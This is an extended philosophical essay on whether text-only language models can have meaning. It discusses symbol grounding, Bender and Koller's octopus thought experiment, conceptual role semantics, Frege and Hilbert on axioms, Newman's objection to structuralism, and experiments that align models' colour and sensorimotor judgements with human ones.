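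Harnad admits that nobody understands how models do so well without grounding. One of his "hunches" is that a huge body of sentences may resemble what it describes in a way a single sentence does not. If so, his claim that models lack grounding completely is harder to accept, because the resemblance would connect their training text to the world. He could reply that resemblance isn't enough for understanding, since a camera can produce a photograph that resembles a horse without understanding anything.

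### What images add to a model's words

If grounding a few hundred words could give meaning to all the others, one might expect training with images to greatly change what a model knows about words. The most informative experiments compare a text-only model with a version of the same model trained further on images.

In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as which fruit has the roughest skin (the right answer is pineapple). Across four matched pairs of models, the versions trained on images scored only 2.32 percentage points higher on average. These models are no longer recent, but the comparison within each pair is still useful.

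Small differences like this could mean that text already contains most of what the questions require. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, found that instructing a text-only model to "see" or "hear" makes its internal states more like those of models trained on images or sound. According to *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, if grounded and ungrounded models don't measurably differ, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the questions at hand. That is reasonable for questions about what a model knows, but less so for denotation, since two systems could give the same answers even if only one system's words were connected to anything.

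Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, found a clearer difference. They described scenes in words and asked questions that required knowing, for example, that a dog is a mammal. In six of seven pairs of models, the one trained on images did better, although it received only text. But when they asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs performed about equally, and the similarities among their word vectors were nearly the same. Training on images seems to have improved how the models used their knowledge of categories without adding much to it.

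Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested directly whether models use what image training leaves behind. In Chameleon-7B, which handles both text and images, they took the difference between the average text vector and the average image vector and scaled it to length 1. They then removed this direction, v, from the model's internal vectors, h, while it worked on text:

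h ← h − (h · v)v

Accuracy at following directions described in words fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy at evaluating logical formulas rose by 5.6. In a matched text-only model, the same kind of removal lowered accuracy on the directions task by only about 2 points. Other text-only models already relied on such a direction for spatial tasks, and image training only strengthened it in those models. This is strong evidence that pictures can change how a model processes text, but it concerns spatial reasoning more than the senses of particular words.

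Language models also differ from people in the sensory associations they give words. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) discusses a study by Xu and colleagues in which models rated about 4,000 words. The ratings agreed best with people's on qualities such as pleasantness, less well on associations with the senses, and worst on associations with bodily movement. Models trained on images did better on ratings related to vision, but the study compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM, and the models in each pair differ in much besides training on images. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions evidence that further training on some human ratings substantially improves a model's own ratings, so numbers can supply part of what the model did not get from senses.

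The experiment closest to Harnad's picture uses images to give some words a starting representation and leaves the model to learn the rest from text alone. Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, replaced the random starting vectors of some words in a small model with averages of image features. The vector for "banana", for instance, averaged features from the parts of photographs labelled "banana". The model then trained only on text, about 10 million words. About 10 per cent of the vocabulary in that text had image-based vectors, a much larger share than a MinSet.

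The model became slightly better at preferring sentences like "A cucumber is green" to "A dune is green". It ended two to three percentage points ahead of a model with random starting vectors, and grammar tests showed no consistent difference. It is unclear whether the image-based words caused the gain, because they were also the more frequent ones. After Bylinina corrected for frequency, pairs of nouns gained about equally whether or not they included image-based words. Adding vectors from computer-generated images for another 1,155 words did not improve results further, but the test was weak because these vectors were so alike.

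By the end of training, the image-based vectors pointed in almost entirely new directions. Their average cosine with their starting values fell from 1 to about 0.15. The pattern of similarities among them partly survived, correlating at 0.31 with the original, compared with 0.10 in the model that started from random vectors. So the photographs had a lasting effect on the relations among the words. But the finished model could not recognise a banana, and on Harnad's account its words still lacked grounding.

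## The eavesdropping octopus and meaning as use

A dictionary contains only definitions, whereas language models learn mostly from text in which people tell one another things, ask questions and argue. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, describe a learner in this position. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.)

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. O, a "hyper-intelligent deep-sea octopus", taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer each of A's messages. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place.

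Bender and Koller think O could get away with this as long as A only chats about her day, because such messages mostly serve a social purpose and the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O has never come across a coconut or a rope. It answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that after messages with similar wording. A may accept the reply, but only because she supplies its meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she means, and she would discover the deception if she survived long enough.

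According to an oral history in Quanta Magazine (2025), arguments among language researchers about "meaning" and "understanding" came to a head with Bender and Koller's paper. The octopus story resembles Searle's Chinese room, but Searle assumed that the room's answers were perfect, whereas Bender and Koller predict that O's answers will eventually go wrong. They therefore make a claim about understanding and a prediction about behaviour, and either could be right without the other.

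### How much the definition settles

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with a form, for instance to get someone to open a window. If E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, meaning is a relation between the two:

M ⊆ E × I

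Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Listeners rely on both the expression's standing meaning, which stays the same across occasions, and what they know about the situation. "Never ask two China trips to the same party" makes sense once a listener realises that a "China trip" can be a person who has just been to China. Bender and Koller leave open what standing meanings are, but they require some way of interpreting them, such as testing them for truth against a model of the world.

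Standing meaning is the nearest thing in this scheme to Frege's sense, since speakers share it and it bears on truth. But the octopus story is mostly about denotation. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, and couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects. As in Searle's room, the words have both a sense and a denotation, and the question is whether O grasps either.

Much of the answer follows from defining meaning as a relation between expressions and intents. O receives expressions but never an expression paired with an intent, so it never observes that relation. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that systems that deal only with forms then fail to understand by definition. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the proof convincing on some mainstream definitions of "meaning", but not all.

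The definition does not settle whether O could infer what it never observes. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares O to the astronomers who worked out how the planets move from observations they did not at first understand. Many theories fitted the data, and a preference for simpler ones helped the astronomers choose. O could likewise look for the simplest account of life above the sea that explains the messages. O's position is somewhat worse, because the astronomers could see the planets and already had a language for describing them. Guerzhoy also suggests that O might begin with messages about the tides, but he admits that this is a kind of cheating, since O can feel the tides itself. Still, Bender and Koller need a separate argument to show that O can't learn the meaning relation just because it never observes it.

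Some evidence suggests that models do recover intents from text. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), every test message ended by presenting an object in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is". Only the opening showed whether the writer wanted to share the object or have it critically assessed. The study used 60 objects and eight wordings for each intent, and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the intent from a model's internal states when the wordings were new to the classifier. According to the paper's full title, models represent the intent more reliably than they act on it. By Bender and Koller's definition, telling these two intents apart is a small piece of understanding. They could reply that the difference shows up in text anyway, because praise tends to follow one kind of message and criticism the other, whereas nothing on the cable resembles a coconut. That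 reply is fair, but it narrows their claim from meaning in general to the meaning of words for things.

### Bears, sums and catapults

Bender and Koller tried the bear example on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its suggestions included punching the bear with a stick and strapping the sticks to one's chest before running away. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six and ten. They judged that GPT-2 could not do the sum, and said they would argue the same of "any pure LM".

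The prediction about arithmetic was wrong. Guerzhoy cites work from 2023 in which small transformers learned to add. That result also weakens Bender and Koller's more general argument that O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people always have new things to talk about. There are infinitely many sums too, but a learner that has found the rule for carrying doesn't need to memorise them.

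Current chatbots can also answer the plea for help with a bear, giving the usual advice, such as not to run. But O has overheard only two islanders making small talk, while a chatbot's training text includes wilderness guides. A person could pass on a guide's advice without ever having seen a bear, so tasks that require improvisation are more informative about understanding.

The closest thing to a test of the catapult is in *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an experiment where models designed boulder-throwing machines in the video game *Besiege*. A model reads a description of the task and the available parts, then writes a program specifying which part attaches to which face of another, and the game simulates the result. Strong models sometimes produced a recognisable launcher with a pivot, a counterweight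 and a holder for the boulder, and some of these machines worked. Others failed because a part faced the wrong way or lacked support, even when the model had described a sensible mechanism. The models did better when they could use the simulation results to revise a design. People new to the game also found the tasks difficult, and the study left out the newest models.

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, tested ten models on tasks from a set of 14,000 that involve improvising with everyday objects, as A must with her sticks. A key can open a sealed box, for instance, because its tip is rigid and sharp. The models often chose a plausible object, but their performance fell by more than 60 per cent when they also had to identify the right part and the property that makes it work. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) found a similar weakness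 in models that also receive images. These models may propose a plausible use without checking whether the chosen part has the required property. So failing to improvise is not a reliable sign that a system has learned only from text.

Success is not conclusive either. O's deception is a weak form of the Turing test, because A has no reason to suspect that she is talking to anyone but B. By 2024 GPT-4 had passed a more demanding version, according to *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). But most current chatbots are no longer text-only, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in looking back on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, so their success doesn't show what can be learned from text alone.

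*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes Bender and Koller's argument as a combination of referentialism, on which meaning is a relation between words and things, and pragmatism, on which understanding shows in behaviour. Good answers undermine the pragmatist part but not the referentialist part. *The Vector Grounding Problem* retells the story with an octopus that nobody ever catches, and whose messages still mean nothing to it. Bender and Koller similarly say they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding if models trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as accurately as models trained on matched sentences. This is consistent, but it means that their case rests on the definition of meaning and the bear was never essential to it.

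### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject that definition. They say Bender and Koller assume that denotation is the key to meaning, and they list expressions for which this looks false. "Justice" and "wit" have no obvious denotation. Nobody has made an aphid-sized accordion, and there is no King of San Francisco, although people can work out that he would live in the Presidio. As with "Odysseus", most of the words around these expressions do denote something.

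Piantadosi and Hill's main example is "postage stamp". Most people picture a small piece of printed paper, but a country could make its stamps of glass, or sell stamps larger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the term has considered all these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that its denotation can't determine the concept. The concept is roughly that of something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards appeared, everyone who knew what a stamp was could tell that people might buy stamps with them. On this view, a word's meaning is its conceptual role, the way it relates to other concepts.

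They borrow another example from Block, the equation f = m · a, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining them. Most people can't say what force and mass ultimately are, but their thoughts about the equation are not meaningless.

The stamp example shows that nobody learns the term by memorising everything it denotes, but not that the term could have its meaning if it denoted nothing. A person who knows the role can use it to recognise a glass stamp, and Piantadosi and Hill themselves say that the right relationships allow one to determine the reference. That is close to Frege's view that sense determines denotation. Using the role this way works for someone who can already recognise letters and payments, but for O, "letter" is another word with a role. The physics example has a similar gap, since people who can't define force can still push things.

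Piantadosi and Hill treat denotation as one optional aspect of a word's role, important for some words and not for others. O lacks some of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, just as a person may know the word "water" but not that water is H₂O. This comparison understates what O lacks, because a person who knows no chemistry can still find water and drink it.

Piantadosi and Hill consider it an empirical question whether a model can learn conceptual roles from text. Bender and Koller call the messages on the cable a projection of the islanders' intents and consider it hopeless to reconstruct the intents from them. Piantadosi and Hill also call text a projection, but of how people use concepts, and they are optimistic about recovering that use from it. They cite a 1980 result that one can sometimes recover the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a record of a single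 changing quantity. They also cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and often leaves the right space for a zinc ion, although its training data contained none. This is good evidence that learning to predict can uncover structure missing from the data. But AlphaFold's data already describe the shapes of proteins, so the example doesn't show how a learner could get from words to things.

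### Role in place of sense

Conceptual role semantics is older than language models. For Block, a word's role includes the inferences a person draws with it, the perceptions that lead her to accept sentences containing it, and what she does as a result. In 1977 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed a precise criterion for when two sentences have the same role. For a given person, sentences A and B have the same role if

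P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every sentence C,

where P(A | C) is the probability she gives to A on the assumption that C is true. Let A be "The morning star has clouds" and B "The evening star has clouds". If C is A itself, P(A | C) is 1. But someone who doesn't know that the two are the same planet will give B a lower probability, so for her the sentences differ in role. This is the kind of difference that Frege introduced senses to explain.

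A language model also calculates conditional probabilities, but they are probabilities that certain words come next, not that a sentence is true. After the opening of a fairy tale, a sentence about a dragon may be very likely to appear even though it is very unlikely to be true. A model may represent something more like Field's probabilities internally, but its training objective doesn't guarantee that it does.

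A word's conceptual role doesn't seem to fix its denotation. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there and people here could have reasoned with the word "water" in the same way, yet the word would have denoted different liquids. Block therefore prefers a two-factor theory that combines conceptual role, which is inside a person's head, with causal and social relations between words and the world, which supply denotation. The factors are not entirely separate, because he thinks how a word functions in thought determines which of those relations matter for it.

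The two-factor theory offers the clearest account so far of how a machine could have something like sense without denotation. If a word can have one factor without the other, a text-only model might have the roles without the relations to the world. But a role is only partly like a Fregean sense. For Frege, words with the same sense must have the same denotation, whereas in Putnam's story words with the same role have different denotations. So even if "Venus" had the same role in a model as in an astronomer's head, the model might still lack the astronomer's sense.

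Fodor and Lepore raise a related difficulty. If meaning has two factors, something should make them match. Otherwise a sentence could have the role of "4 is a prime number" and yet be true exactly when water is wet. Block begins to answer this by suggesting that role helps to select the right relations, but he doesn't say which relations those are for any particular word.

### Whether two speakers can share a role

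Fodor and Lepore's best-known objection is that conceptual roles vary too much from person to person to be meanings. Suppose A believes that coconuts float and B believes that they sink. A will infer "it will float" from "it is a coconut", and B won't. If every inference counts towards the role, "coconut" has different roles for the two of them. Then A's "Coconuts float" and B's "Coconuts don't float" don't contradict each other, because "coconut" expresses a different concept in each. Since no two people agree about everything, they would never mean the same thing by any word. But Frege wanted one person to be able to doubt the same thought that another asserts.

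A defender could count only some inferences as part of a word's meaning, such as the one from "coconut" to "fruit" but not the one to "floats". That requires a line between these inferences and those that only reflect beliefs, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that there is no principled way to draw it. Fodor and Lepore think the defender needs the line. Someone who believes that brown cows are dangerous will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but not from "brown" or from "cow". People could not understand new phrases unless the sense of a phrase came from the senses of its words, so this inference can't be part of the sense of "brown cow".

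Another defence is that roles need only be similar. Fodor and Lepore reply that this is circular, because to count the inferences A and B share, we must already know that "float" means the same to both, and that depends on its role. Piantadosi and Hill's emphasis on the geometry of a model's vectors suggests a way to avoid the circularity. We can measure how close "coconut" is to "mango", "nail" and other words in one system, do the same in another, and compare the two sets of distances. We have to match the words, but we don't have to assume that any of them has the same role in both. Anders Søgaard uses similar comparisons to argue that a model's words can be matched with things, which is the subject of the next section.

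Comparing distances avoids the circle, but it yields only degrees of likeness. That may be enough for conversation, where Frege tolerated speakers who attached different senses to "Aristotle", but not for a proof or for saying that B doubts exactly what A asserts. The problem is worse for a model, because its internal numbers change with every step of training. If having the same sense required having the same role, "coconut" could acquire a new sense at each step. Piantadosi and Hill accept gradual change. They say the discovery that water is H₂O enriched a concept that already had some meaning. But meanings that grow with every new fact, like those of the nodes in SNePS, are not Frege's senses.

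### What assertions can teach

Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked to run a program. They say the request is unfair because nothing in the code shows what programs do. Critics pointed out that programmers write tests into their code, such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`. Since programmers mostly write assertions they expect to hold, a learner could get some idea of what the expressions denote. Bender and Koller accept this, but say a human developer must equip such a learner to interpret the tests, so it has partial grounding.

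Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much such assertions could teach. They give the learner an oracle that answers any question of the form "Do e and e′ denote the same thing in the context κ?" In symbols,

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

The learner can make finitely many queries to the oracle and must then give each expression a code. A second program, with no access to the oracle, receives the codes of two expressions and a context, and must decide whether the expressions denote the same thing in that context.

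This is possible if every expression denotes the same thing wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals the given expression. The expression's code is the position of the first match. The first match for both "2+6" and "4+4" is "8", so they get the same code.

These codes don't reveal what "8" denotes, since the oracle would give the same answers if the numerals stood for planets and the plus sign for a matching operation on planets. They also erase differences in sense. If the method worked for English, "the morning star" and "the evening star" would get the same code. The learner would know which expressions share a denotation, but not what they denote or what their senses are.

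Merrill and colleagues then prove that the task can become impossible when denotation varies with context. Their example uses programs of this form:

`def leq(): return n < M`
`print(leq())`

Here n is an ordinary number that changes from program to program, while M has a fixed value, possibly infinite, that the learner isn't given. The learner has to determine when `leq()` denotes the same as `True`. Suppose it queries n = 3, n = 10 and n = 500, and the two are the same each time. M could be infinite, but it could also be 501, in which case the two differ from n = 501 onwards. However many such queries the learner makes, the results also fit some finite M for which `leq()` and `True` differ at larger n. So no method that stops after finitely many queries can produce codes that work for every M.

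The proof is correct, but its standard is demanding, since the learner must be right about every n. If n never exceeded 1,000, ten well-chosen questions would be enough, because each could halve the remaining possibilities. More importantly, a person who could run these programs but didn't know M would be no better off, because she would see "True" every time and couldn't rule out a different result later. So the theorem is more about the limits of finite evidence than about what grounding adds, unless grounding would somehow reveal M.

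Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect something similar to hold. In their model, denotation depends only on the surrounding text, whereas in English the denotation of "that dog" may depend on where the speaker is looking, which would make a text-only learner's task harder. But the oracle makes the task easier than it really is, because it answers every question truthfully, while people write fiction, make mistakes and seldom state the obvious.

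### Slabs and commitments

People often attribute the slogan "meaning is use" to the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he describes a builder and an assistant whose whole language consists of the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". When the builder calls "Slab!", the assistant brings a slab. Knowing the word means being able to play one's part in this activity. Wittgenstein writes that for a large class of cases, though not for all, "the meaning of a word is its use in the language".

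Meaning as use differs from conceptual role semantics. The builders' words have a use but hardly any conceptual role, because the builders never infer one sentence from another. If O listened to the builder through a cable, it might learn to predict every call, but it wouldn't learn the use of "slab", because that includes bringing slabs, which the cable doesn't carry. Bender and Koller likewise insist that "use" in the slogan does not mean distribution in text. But they explain use by what speakers intend, whereas Wittgenstein generally resists explaining meaning by something in the speaker's mind.

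Wittgenstein's examples of activities with words include some that don't involve fetching things, such as telling jokes, translating, thanking, greeting and solving arithmetic problems. A text-only model can do these, at least outwardly, and O does some of them when it makes small talk with A. A model that can operate software can also delete a file when a user tells it to, which is quite like fetching a slab. So whether a model's text counts as use in Wittgenstein's sense depends on the word. It may count for "file" and "thank you", but not for "coconut" if the model can only talk about coconuts.

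Using words correctly may not be enough for understanding, either. Schlangen (2022) distinguishes conforming to a rule from following it. A music box conforms to the rules of harmony but doesn't follow them. For Wittgenstein, following a rule belongs to a practice in which people can make mistakes and correct one another. Users do correct chatbots, and developers train them on people's judgements of their answers, so models are not wholly outside such practices. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that the symbol grounding problem arises for natural language only if we accept questionable theories of meaning. If norms of use are enough for meaning, a word needs no further link to its denotation. But the norms for using "slab" involve actual slabs, so this argument helps a text-only model most with words whose use is itself verbal.

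The American philosopher Robert Brandom gives the central place to making assertions and giving reasons for them. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment. Someone who says that a ball is red must be ready to justify it if challenged, and she allows others to rely on it. She is also committed to the claim that the ball has a colour, and she may not add that it is green all over. A parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red takes on no such commitment.

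Like conceptual role semantics, Brandom's view makes inference central, but it concerns the inferences people ought to draw rather than the ones they actually draw. A and B may therefore be subject to the same standards for "coconut" even though they reason differently. This weakens Fodor and Lepore's objection but does not remove it, because Brandom accepts that what follows from a claim depends on a person's other commitments. People in a conversation therefore have to keep track of one another's commitments as well as their own.

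Assertion also shows which symbol stands for truth, which the relations among symbols don't show on their own. Piantadosi and Hill say that the symbol AND means conjunction only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. AND gives TRUE only when both inputs are TRUE. If we swap the labels TRUE and FALSE throughout, we get an operation that gives FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, which is OR. As with "big" and "small" in the four-word dictionary, we can't tell AND from OR by the pattern unless we know which label stands for truth. In a community of speakers, this is easy to tell because people assert what they take to be true and hold one another to it.

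Language models can do much of what Brandom describes. They give reasons when asked, draw consequences from what they have said and withdraw claims that turn out to be inconsistent. It is less clear whether they undertake commitments. Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund. The text is a move in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, but it commits the airline, not the model. The customer will hold the airline to the promise, and nobody will accuse the model of breaking its word if it tells the next customer the opposite.

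For Brandom, commitment is a social status, so people could in principle start to treat models as having commitments of their own. A's attitude to O shows why that alone would not be enough. She takes "Cool idea, great job!" as a judgement and would expect its author to defend it. But she believes the author is B, who has said nothing, and O could not explain what is good about the catapult.

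## Colour words learned from text: whether relations among words fix what they denote

A text-only model has only text to learn from, just as the octopus had only messages. Frege argued with the mathematician David Hilbert about a similar kind of learning.

In 1899 Hilbert published axioms for geometry without first explaining what points and lines are. One axiom states that two different points determine a straight line, and another that, of any three points on a line, exactly one lies between the other two. Hilbert held that the axioms themselves define "point", "line" and "between". Frege objected by letter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* (2007) quotes Hilbert's reply that a theory is only a "scaffolding" of concepts and the relations between them. If someone took Hilbert's points to be the system "love, law, chimney-sweep" and assumed that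 the axioms held for it, Pythagoras' theorem would hold too.

The correspondence ended in 1900. Hilbert would not agree to publish it, so Frege restated his objections in *On the Foundations of Geometry* (1903, translated in 1960).

### Frege's watch

Frege asks how the axioms could help him decide whether his watch is a point. The first axiom is about two points, so he would already need to know that some other object is a point. He would then have to establish whether that object and the watch determine a straight line, but only the same axioms explain "determine" and "straight line". Even with the complete list of axioms, he would not know whether they hold for his watch or how to find out.

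Frege contrasts this with an ordinary definition from arithmetic. Two numbers are congruent modulo 3 if 3 divides their difference, so 2 and 8 are congruent, because 8 − 2 = 6. He then imitates Hilbert by writing axioms for "congruent" instead. Every number is congruent to itself. If one number is congruent to a second and the second to a third, the first is congruent to the third. Adding congruent numbers to congruent numbers gives congruent sums. Anyone who already understands congruence can see that these axioms are true, but they don't imply that 2 is congruent to 8. They would still be true if "congruent" meant "equal", and then 2 and 8 would not be congruent. They would also be true if every number were congruent to every other.

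Axioms also cannot guarantee that a word denotes anything. Frege imagines someone who introduces the word "god" with the axioms "Every god is omnipotent" and "There is at least one god". If this were a legitimate way to define a word, it would prove that God exists.

Like the holists, Frege uses the comparison with simultaneous equations, but as a criticism of Hilbert. He asks how anyone knows that Hilbert's equations have a solution, or only one. He concludes that the axioms don't define the concept of a point, but at most a higher-level concept that covers the points of ordinary geometry and also, for example, certain pairs of numbers.

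Hilbert would hardly have disagreed, since he wrote that any theory applies to infinitely many systems of basic elements. He relied on this in his proofs. To show that his axioms were consistent, he interpreted "point" as a pair of numbers and checked that the axioms then expressed truths about numbers. Both men accepted that the axioms leave open what "point" denotes, but they disagreed about whether that was a defect. It isn't a defect if the aim is to prove the axioms consistent. But knowing how a model's word "red" relates to other words doesn't help settle whether it denotes red, if something else could equally well stand in the same relations.

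### Three colour words and three hues

Relations among words can still rule out many possibilities. Suppose a learner knows how far apart the words "red", "orange" and "blue" are in meaning, and has to match them with three hues. Let d(v, w) be the distance between two words and D(x, y) the distance between two hues. An assignment f of hues to words fits if

D(f(v), f(w)) = d(v, w) for every pair of words v and w.

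If all the distances are 5, all 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 assignments fit, and the learner cannot tell which is right.

Now suppose that "red" and "orange" are 3 apart, "red" and "blue" 6 apart, and "orange" and "blue" 8 apart, and that the three hues have the same distances between them. Then only one assignment of words to hues fits. Only one pair of hues is 3 apart, so "red" and "orange" must denote those two, and "blue" must denote the third. Of the first two hues, only one is 6 away from the hue for "blue", so "red" denotes that one and "orange" denotes the other.

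The general rule is that relations fix denotations at best up to an exchange that preserves the structure. Let π be a way of exchanging the hues with one another that leaves every distance unchanged. If f fits, then so does the assignment that gives each word w the hue π(f(w)), because

D(π(f(v)), π(f(w))) = D(f(v), f(w)) = d(v, w).

Twelve hues evenly spaced around a circle allow 24 such exchanges, since the circle can be turned by any number of steps and can also be flipped over. A lopsided arrangement may allow only the one that leaves every hue in place. The four-word dictionary allowed an exchange that swapped "big" with "small" and "house" with "hut". How far text could narrow down the denotations of colour words therefore depends partly on how lopsided the similarities among colours are, which researchers can measure.

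### Newman's objection

The example with distances of 3, 6 and 8 had only one solution because the learner was choosing among three hues whose distances were already settled. But if we stipulated that the distances between a teapot, a Tuesday and the number 9 were 3, 6 and 8, the colour words would fit them just as well.

The British mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who had argued a year earlier that we know only the structure of the physical world, not the properties and relations that have this structure. Demopoulos and Friedman explain in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that for any collection with the right number of things, some relation among them has the structure in question. So if Russell were right, we could learn nothing from physics about the unobserved world except how many things it contains. Russell wrote to Newman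 that he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed this himself.

Newman also answers the objection that stipulated distances are not real relations. Suppose we want a relation that links one object to each of three others but doesn't link those three to one another. We can label the first object with a Latin letter and the others with Greek letters. Having labels from different alphabets is a real relation, and it has the required structure. It is an unimportant relation, but we can't tell from the structure which relations are important. In the same year, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar problem and proposed to treat "founded" relations, roughly the natural ones that people can experience, as a basic notion of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman find it absurd to call this logic. It would be less absurd to say only that some relations are more natural than others, but a learner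 could not discover which ones from structure alone.

Some philosophers think Newman's objection proves less than this. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, our knowledge does amount to a claim about the number of things. On the second, we know how objects are related but not which objects they are, and this knowledge is far from trivial. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, also denies that Newman has shown structural claims to be uninformative. These replies may save Russell, but they don't help much with denotation, because the second reading leaves open which objects the words pick out. A person who says that red looks more like orange than like blue says something informative, but she relies on "looks like" having its usual denotation. For a text-only model, the denotation of "looks like" is also in doubt.

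Experiments can therefore show whether there is only one good way to match colour words with hues, but only after we have chosen to match them with hues. We need a reason for that choice other than the match itself.

### Matching colours without labels

Researchers began by comparing how models and people arrange colours. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) cites a 2021 case study of colour that he wrote with Mostafa Abdou and others as part of the evidence that models organise concepts in ways that resemble how the world is organised. A later study found correlations of up to 0.8 between GPT models' and people's judgements of how similar 23 colours are to one another.

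A correlation can't test the exchange argument, because someone must first pair each colour in one set with the same colour in the other. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, did not pair the colours beforehand. They had data from 426 people with typical colour vision, who had seen pairs drawn from 93 colours and rated how different the two colours looked on a scale from 0 to 7. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same question, identifying each colour by its HEX code, the notation web designers use.

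A computer then looked for the pairing that brought the two tables of differences closest together, without any information about which colour was which. In simplified form, it looked for the assignment f that minimises

Σ (D(i, j) − D′(f(i), f(j)))²,

where D holds the people's ratings, D′ holds the model's, and the sum runs over all pairs of colours i and j. The actual method also allows partial matches. Because such a search can get stuck on a poor solution, the researchers ran it 500 times and kept the result with the smallest mismatch. Only then did they use the labels to count how many colours it had matched correctly. For comparison, they did the same with RGB and LAB, two standard systems that describe a colour by three numbers, and with ratings from 257 people with red-green colour blindness.

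| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation, using labels | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random pairing would match about 1 per cent. The result for GPT-4 is good evidence that human colour judgements are asymmetrical. If colours could swap places without changing the differences people judge between them, the computer could not have identified the right pairing. The result for LAB shows that correlating with people's judgements does not guarantee correct matches, since LAB correlates almost as well as GPT-4 does but hardly any of its colours are matched correctly.

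The study is much weaker evidence about what a model can learn from text alone. GPT-4's training apparently included images. GPT-3.5, which trained only on text, matched 11 of the 93 colours, but the two models differ in other ways, so images may not explain the gap. A HEX code also specifies how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit, unlike an ordinary colour word. The models could not simply have compared these amounts, because RGB would then have done as well as GPT-4, but they did start from measurements of the colours.

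### Smells, textures and movements

Colour may be an unusually favourable case because people compare colours so often. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covered much more than colour, with four models rating words on 18 features. Seven features had no direct connection with the senses or movement, six concerned the senses (for example, how much one experiences a flower by smelling it), and five concerned movements of different parts of the body.

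People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers tested whether a model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for features unrelated to the senses or movement, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of the sensory and movement comparisons without a clear shortfall were GPT-4's. The two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, fell short on every sensory and movement feature.

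These models are no longer recent, but the pattern suggests that text conveys some relations among words much better than others. Xu and colleagues propose that people may describe movements less often in writing, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

A follow-up, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, measured how far training on human ratings can make up for this. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on such ratings, then used the model's ratings for senses and movement to calculate the similarities among 1,572 English words. The correlation with similarities calculated from people's ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for the English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's ratings for movement also improved. The form of the training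 also mattered, since a version trained on questions and answers improved much less.

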